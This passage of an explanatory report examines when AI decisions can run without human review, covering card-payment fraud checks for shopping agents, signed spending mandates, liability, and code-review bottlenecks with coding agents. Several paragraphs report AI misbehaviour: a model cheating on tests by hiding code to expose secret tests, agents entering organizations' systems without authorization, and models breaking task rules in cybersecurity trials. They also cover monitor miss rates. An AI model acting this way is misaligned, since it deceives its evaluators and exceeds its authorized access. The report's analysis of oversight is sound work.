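The work did not always shrink, as airline analysts and ad buyers show, and each remaining decision affects far more cases.

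Some of the work moved to people outside the organization. Cardholders check their statements for fraud, doctors' offices resubmit denied claims, and Robodebt's recipients had to disprove debts that the government had never properly established.

In Michigan the agency mostly postponed human review. Judges heard the appeals, and by August 2017 staff had reviewed all 62,784 unappealed findings, including the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone. CSG, a contractor on the project, had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The staff may have had good reason to hesitate, since a quarterly wage total doesn't show whether someone meant to cheat. Airline analysts can change a forecast they distrust, whereas the Michigan agency treated the same kind of doubt as a fault and used MiDAS to remove it.

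## Purchases made by AI agents on card networks

Banks' fraud software was trained on card payments made by people, but AI agents now make some purchases. The card issuer's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to approve a purchase chosen by another program. These purchases show which parts of the card system relied on a person placing the order.

### What a fraud model loses

When someone buys online, the shop can send the card issuer up to 150 pieces of information through 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for checking a shopper's identity. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, lists the device, browser settings, IP address location and behaviour such as typing rhythm. If the customer is using her usual phone in her home town and typing normally, the issuer can approve the payment without asking her anything.

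An agent running in a data centre provides almost none of this evidence, because nobody is typing and the internet address belongs to a server. The issuer's software flags a possible bot and asks for a fingerprint or a texted code. The agent can't supply either, so the payment times out and the bank has wrongly declined a legitimate purchase. Accepting all such traffic would be risky because thieves use bots too. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that merchants face the same choice between turning away customers' agents and admitting hostile bots.

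Shopping habits also become less informative, because an agent waiting for a price to fall may buy at 4 a.m. from a shop the customer has never used.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) simulated purchases by AI agents. Ogunsusi works on fraud risk at American Express, but the payments were synthetic. Adding behavioural data, such as past spending, raised a fraud-detection model's F1 score from 52.1% to 67.5%. Adding facts about the agent, such as its identity and spending limit, raised it only to 69.5%.

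The system caught every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope and 99.7% of impersonators, but only 72.3% of legitimate agents that an attacker had manipulated or taken over. This pattern is plausible because these agents still have the right identity and permissions. The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on how the simulation modeled the attackers.

### How agents prove they have permission

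Card networks distinguish payments that the cardholder makes from payments that a merchant makes later with stored card details, such as a monthly subscription. For a stored-card payment, the merchant must refer to an earlier payment in which the cardholder proved her identity. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither type. The cardholder is absent, and if the agent chose a shop she has never used, there is no earlier payment to refer to.

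Companies have built several schemes to fill this gap. Most use tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. They also use digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer match the message if anyone alters it.

| Scheme | Developer | Evidence of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | A stored instruction, a token, and signed messages identifying the agent, the shopper and the payment details |
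| Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google for Verifiable Intent | A token issued for the agent and a signed record of the shopper's instructions |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | Limits signed by the shopper and a purchase signed by the agent |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | A token that works only for one merchant and one cart total |

Both card networks require agents to register. In the OpenAI and Stripe scheme, the AI model never handles the card details. A thief who stole a token issued for a $92 order could not spend it elsewhere, but the token doesn't show whether the shopper wanted the goods.

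### One purchase with signed limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a detailed public specification. If a shopper asks an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes when the price drops below $100, the agent drafts two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items and merchants. The payment mandate limits the spending. According to the protocol's *Payment Mandate* specification, it can set a price range, a total budget, a list of permitted sellers, a choice of card and conditions for repeat purchases.

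The shopper reads these limits on a screen that no language model may control. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with her key. She can then close the app. The mandates also name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as practical.

A week later the price falls to $92. The merchant signs an offer stating the item and the price, and the agent signs two final mandates for that exact offer. The company that holds the shopper's card details checks the signatures and the spending limits, then issues a token. The merchant checks that the shoes meet her conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The request then goes to the issuer, which still decides whether to approve it.

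These checks would stop the agent from paying $104. The specification requires ordinary code for every check because it treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the limits should hold even if a dishonest seller has tricked the language model. They also cap the shopper's loss at $100 instead of her full credit limit. But if she lets the agent buy repeatedly at up to $100 a time and sets no total budget, 30 purchases could cost her $3,000.

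A merchant that isn't sure what the shopper wants can require her to come back and choose. In one of Google's examples, she asks for two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000, and three sets of seats qualify. The merchant can show her all three or sell her the cheapest. It is in effect setting a review threshold, and it has to weigh the sales it would lose by asking her against the complaints it would get if it guessed wrong.

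### Authorized, but wrong

Signed limits help with disputes in which the agent clearly broke its instructions. They also help the merchant if the shopper approved blue shoes on screen and later complains that she wanted red.

The difficult case is an agent that follows its instructions and still buys the wrong thing. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, imagine a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have chosen. Nobody stole the card and the merchant sent what the agent ordered, so this is not fraud in the usual sense. Code can check a price, a size or a shop's name, but not whether a purchase is the "best deal".

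Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also can't show that the agent chose well. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized.

What the agent buys also depends on the model behind it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested different AI models on the same selection of products in a simulated shop and found that they favoured very different ones. Two shoppers could sign identical limits and receive different shoes because their apps use different models. A company could also change what its customers receive by updating its model, even if their instructions stay the same.

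*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) provides a way to test how easily sellers could influence these choices. Its software sits between the agent and a simulated shop and presents two similar products, for example from the same category with matching ratings. The agent must put one in the cart. The software can alter one of the products, such as by adding a nudge to its page. If the agent then chooses that product more often, the change is probably the cause.

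A seller could run similar tests to learn what a popular model tends to choose, then win orders without improving its goods. Made-for-advertising sites exploited bidding software in a similar way. Signed limits would not prevent this, because every purchase could stay within them. A budget caps each shopper's loss, but one model can repeat a mistake for everyone who uses it. As with State Farm's car valuations, few people would go to court over their share of the loss.

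### Who pays for the wrong shoes

In the United States, a customer's liability for a purchase made by her AI agent depends partly on the card. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, federal law presumes a debit payment is authorized if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. The $50 and $500 limits on her liability cover only unauthorized payments, so they don't apply.

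A credit card payment by an agent probably counts as authorized too. But credit card law lets a customer dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If she wins, the merchant usually bears the loss, even if it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

FBT Gibbons notes that some agents can pay in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, through a system called x402. Customers who pay this way have no right to a chargeback.

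Visa published rules for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The rules require agent providers to register, verify the shopper's instructions, enforce the shopper's limits and keep records. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the rules, which make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It also says that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a reason code for an agent's mistake. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules.

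American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases made by registered AI agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets each network decide who is liable. Its first version proposed that the user, the merchant or the issuer should be accountable in the vast majority of cases, and the agent only if one of its crucial decisions proved wrong. This would spare agent providers most of the losses, which is clearly in Google's interest.

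A New York enforcement attorney took the opposite view in November 2026, at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company. The attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would not cover the shoe purchase, because the agent stayed within its instructions.

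Regulators have settled little about purchases made by AI agents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering who may access a customer's financial data on her behalf, but FBT Gibbons says this will not decide who pays for a purchase she didn't want. Chargeflow, which sells dispute software, reports that as of November 2026 no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK was written for such purchases. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first. Consumer groups have been much less visible in this debate than card networks, law firms and companies that sell dispute services.

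As with scam refunds, whoever pays for mistakes will have the strongest reason to prevent them. Suppose a provider earns $2 on each $90 purchase, and 3% of purchases are wrong and can't be returned. If the provider had to refund them, it would lose an average of $2.70 per purchase, more than it earns, so it would have good reason to ask shoppers to confirm doubtful choices. If shoppers bore the loss, the provider would keep its $2 and might avoid asking, because a shopper who is asked might not buy.

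An agent can usually ask the shopper to approve a purchase first. Concert tickets may sell out within minutes, but a pair of shoes can generally wait until the shopper looks at her phone. Too many prompts, though, would lead shoppers to approve without reading, as Citigroup's traders may have learned to do with warnings.

### Purchases so far

The card networks have published no fraud or dispute rates for agents' purchases, and the known volumes are small. Visa's closed pilot had completed "hundreds" of purchases by December 2025, according to TrendFlows' *When Your AI Agent Picks Up the Tab*, an unsigned blog post. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated bank. In July 2026, Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe, which shoppers authenticated with passkeys, login keys stored on their own devices.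 TinyFish's *Market Pulse* reports that more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants took part.

Trials this small provide almost no evidence about fraud rates. If the pilot covered 500 purchases and agents' payments were fraudulent as often as American debit payments on the traditional signature networks (about 0.12%), there would be a 55% chance of seeing no fraud. The trials also used approved agents and selected merchants, which are probably safer than the open market.

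Visa projects that AI agents will start 25% of all interactions with online shops by 2028, but Visa sells services for agent payments, and an interaction may be only a visit. Visa also cites a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites, which counts visits rather than purchases. *Chargebacks in agentic commerce*, from the payment processor Checkout.com, cites a forecast that card disputes will grow by 24% worldwide between 2025 and 2028. That forecast covers all disputes, and most of the predicted growth comes from payments without a physical card, so it does not show how many disputes agents will cause.

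## Whether the conditions hold for other AI agents

When an AI agent buys shoes, the task ends in a card payment, with a price, a merchant and a bank that can refuse it. Tasks such as writing software, operating a computer or drafting contracts and reports do not share a final step like this, so the conditions that hold for card payments may be missing for agents that do them.

### Time and volume

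Most other AI agents don't have to act within a short time limit. An agent usually works on a programming or office task for minutes or hours, and a person could read the result before it takes effect. As health insurance shows, decisions can be automated without such a limit, but a firm that skips the review does so by choice.

The volume of agents' work is already a problem for reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that in June 2025 told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before the company merges them into the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company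 labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. AI may not explain the whole increase. The paper's more cautious estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is 1.46 times.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

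Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, about 39% at the start of the study and 21% at the end. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

The company's quality figures changed little. The share of pull requests that it merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But a developer who now writes 44 pull requests a month has six or seven go unmerged, compared with about two before. The low rate of undone changes is also weak evidence of quality, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

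The company's developers produced about 7,000 pull requests a month, fewer than the number of payments Visa's network processes in a second. But a reviewer needs longer to judge 60 lines of code than the ten seconds that might be enough to review a payment.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with a trace. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Reviewers'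 comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

### Feedback

Programmers get fast feedback from tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. An agent can run hundreds of tests in minutes and correct its mistakes before anyone sees them.

Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, and an agent can pass them without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested this way. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its practice submissions. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Made-for-advertising sites exploited bidding software in a similar way.

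Research and advice seldom come with tests of whether they are right. An error in a tax memo may be found only when the authorities audit the return three years later, and a bad choice of research project may never be recognized as an error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include such work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

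Slow feedback prevents a firm from measuring how often its agent is wrong. It also makes the agent worse, because developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Agents therefore tend to be least reliable on tasks where their mistakes are hardest to detect.

### How reliable agents are

The best-known measure of agents' reliability is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates these horizons, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about one hour.

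In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the later estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The 80% horizon was therefore still roughly a tenth of the 50% one. Even 80% is a low standard for unchecked work, since one task in five would be wrong.

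Newer models are better, but METR can no longer measure them precisely. Its January update, METR (2026), already had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are all scored automatically and few penalize mistakes, so the results may overstate the models' abilities.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

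| Research task at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks imply, and that at 80% success they are growing far more slowly than forecasters expected. He is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, but success rates that double or nearly triple in seven months are hardly slow progress. A firm that rejects agents today because of these numbers should reconsider within a year.

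Models did worse on other tests of professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on long tasks in 11 fields, and the best model completed 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and all but one scored zero in finance. The tasks are deliberately hard, and safety filters lowered some scores. Still, the best model cost about $51 per attempt, or about $430 per success, and a customer would also have to check about eight attempts to find each success.

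By contrast, Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.2 model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Lee attributes such differences to the fact that benchmark tasks are well defined and self-contained, while workplace tasks depend on other people and changing goals.

### Tasks that differ

Every card payment has an amount, a time, a merchant and an account, so a bank's error rate on last month's payments is some guide to this month's. An agent's tasks may have almost nothing in common. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models, rates too different for an average to describe any one of the tasks.

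An agent's confidence is no better guide. In their experiments on when models pass a case to a person, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was almost exactly right only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one set of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 in one set of decisions about abusive comments.

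A firm can measure each type of task separately, but this takes a long time. Suppose an agent does 150 tasks a month, spread evenly over 50 types, and a 2% limit requires 149 error-free checks of each type. The firm would see three tasks of each type a month, so it would need more than four years to finish its audits, even if it checked every task and found no errors. It would also have to keep the same model throughout. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

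For agents, similarity between tasks matters at least as much as volume. A thousand tasks can justify automation if they are similar, but otherwise they only add to the reviewers' work.

### What one action can cost

An agent with a web browser, a company e-mail account and a password to the customer database has no equivalent of a credit limit or campaign budget to cap the firm's losses. One action can affect systems that belong to others, and the firm may have to pay for damage to those systems as well as its own.

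In 2026, AI developers' own agents entered real organizations' systems without authorization, and the developers responded by pausing some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training those models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, though it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

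Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Stock exchanges have rules that set when trading halts and resumes, but the AI developers decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and they stopped after the damage had occurred.

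Written instructions do not cap the loss either. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in the GDPx tests. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the cap, for example by allowing network connections only to approved addresses.

Many of an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. Software companies keep every earlier version of their code and can restore one within minutes. But restoring the code doesn't bring back data that the faulty version deleted, and nobody can recall an e-mail that a customer has read.

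### Many firms using one model

Two banks with different fraud models will usually make different mistakes, but thousands of firms now run agents on the same few AI models. A single weakness can therefore harm all of them at once, and an update can introduce the weakness everywhere on the same day. Each firm might see one odd error and treat it as bad luck.

Using AI to check AI works less well for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its changes and a second program checks them. If the two fail independently and the checker misses 20% of the mistakes, 2% of the changes contain an error that gets through. If both run on the same model, the checker may share the agent's blind spots and miss 80% of the mistakes, so 8% of the changes contain an error that gets through. In *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab,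 Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) value human roles partly because people tend to fail on different cases from AI. He and colleagues did not measure how many errors the automated reviews missed.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before actions such as deleting a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But under similar conditions, people searching for rare targets gave up early, and a Citigroup trader clicked through hundreds of warnings.

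Developers have responded by having agents ask for permission less often. One method is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can change only certain files and contact only certain addresses. The agent doesn't need permission to act inside it. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in its own use by 84%. This is reasonable because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

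Anthropic's other method, auto mode, replaces the person with a second model that checks each risky action and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small sample of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. A fully attentive person might do better, but one who approves nearly everything might not. Anthropic, which sells the product, did not publish a direct comparison.

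This is management by exception, as in card payments, and the main difference is how much damage a miss can do. When a fraud model misses a theft, the bank or the shop loses a known amount, but a harmful agent action that goes undetected could do almost any amount of damage unless the agent also runs inside a sandbox.

### Insurance

A firm could accept an uncertain loss if an insurer covered it, but some insurers have been trying to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

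Insurers worry less about one large claim than about many claims at once. If an agent wrecks one client's database, an insurer can pay the claim from other clients' premiums. If a faulty update to a popular model does the same to 10,000 clients in a week, the premiums won't be enough. Drought insurance for farmers has this problem too, but there the insurer knows the maximum total payout in advance.

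Other companies have begun to sell the missing cover. Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the start of the policy to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. The reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018.

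An insurer can write such a policy only if it can measure how often the agent makes errors. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a year and each serious error costs $5,000. If it makes one serious error in 10,000 tasks, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year, and if it makes one in 1,000, the insurer expects to pay $500,000. An insurer that can't tell which rate applies will charge for the higher one or refuse coverage. Firms can therefore get insurance most easily for repetitive, well-measured work, although they need it less there than for other work.

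Exclusions can still make a firm more careful, since the firm must pay for its agent's mistakes itself. But its customers are worse off if it goes bankrupt before compensating them.

### Whether firms can create the missing conditions

Optimists about unreviewed agents can point out that older industries also had to build their conditions, such as loss limits in share trading. A firm could do the same for an agent by restricting its access, capping its spending, logging its actions and keeping a way to reverse them. The firm would then stop reviewing one type of task at a time, starting with those whose error rates it has measured.

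Rodríguez Arias and colleagues turn this into a procedure. A bank scores each role on how much human judgement would be lost, how well the firm could cope if the system failed, legal exposure and customers' trust. The scores decide whether software does the work alone, does it under supervision, assists a person or is not used. In a British loan-approval role, for example, software would decide under human supervision because of the legal exposure. The researchers chose the weights by internal agreement and tried the method only on stylized examples, so it is a proposal without evidence that it works.

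The procedure also calls for a warning when software takes over at least 80% of the working time in a process and the law doesn't require a person at any step, even if every step passed on its own. Staff who no longer do any of the work may be unable to take over when the software fails.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and on how long the outcome takes to appear. The amount of work people can verify then limits how much useful work AI can do. The danger is greatest for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Each firm gains by running such tasks unverified, while some of the harm falls on others.

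They also expect the number of people who can check the work to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing its simpler parts, which are the parts that firms automate. A company that stops hiring junior programmers may save money for ten years and then find that nobody can review its code.

Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and the evidence supports only part of it. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers became the bottleneck and the company let more code through unread. The build-up of hidden faults that the model predicts did not appear in the number of undone changes, but it might take years to show. Better tests and automatic comparisons can also reduce the work of checking by replacing some human reading, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them.

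The optimists and pessimists differ mainly over how much valuable work a firm can make repetitive and checkable. The optimists are probably right about narrow tasks, because the controls are ordinary engineering and several already exist. But narrowing a task also removes much of the reason to use an agent. A program that may only copy invoices into one database, within fixed limits, is close to the software firms already had, although it handles untidy invoices better. The work that makes agents attractive is varied and open-ended, and the pessimists have the better argument about that work for now.

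### Tasks that qualify and tasks that do not

The table applies the conditions to some typical tasks. Each example assumes the firm has measured the agent's error rate on that task and found it acceptable.

| Task | When an error shows | What limits the loss | Suitable without review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a software component that has thorough tests | Minutes | The firm can restore the old version | Yes |
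| Copying small invoices into the accounts | Days, if totals must match the orders | A cap on each payment and on the daily total | Yes |
| Sorting customers' e-mails by department | Hours, when staff send them back | A short delay | Yes, except for emergencies |
| Fixing a fault in an old payroll program | Payday or later | Little, unless staff can rerun the payroll | No |
| Changing who can access a live database | Perhaps never | Nothing | No |
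| Giving legal or tax advice | Months or years | Nothing | No |
| Choosing a research project | Years, if at all | The project's budget | No |

The payroll program shows why "writing code" is too broad a category for this decision. An agent might fix it as quickly as it updates the component, with just as short a change. But old programs often have few tests, and their rules may exist only in the memory of the people who wrote them. He et al. found that AI raised developers' output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A firm could make the payroll task suitable by first writing the tests and running the old and new versions side by side for a few months. Someone who understands the payroll would have to decide what the tests should check.
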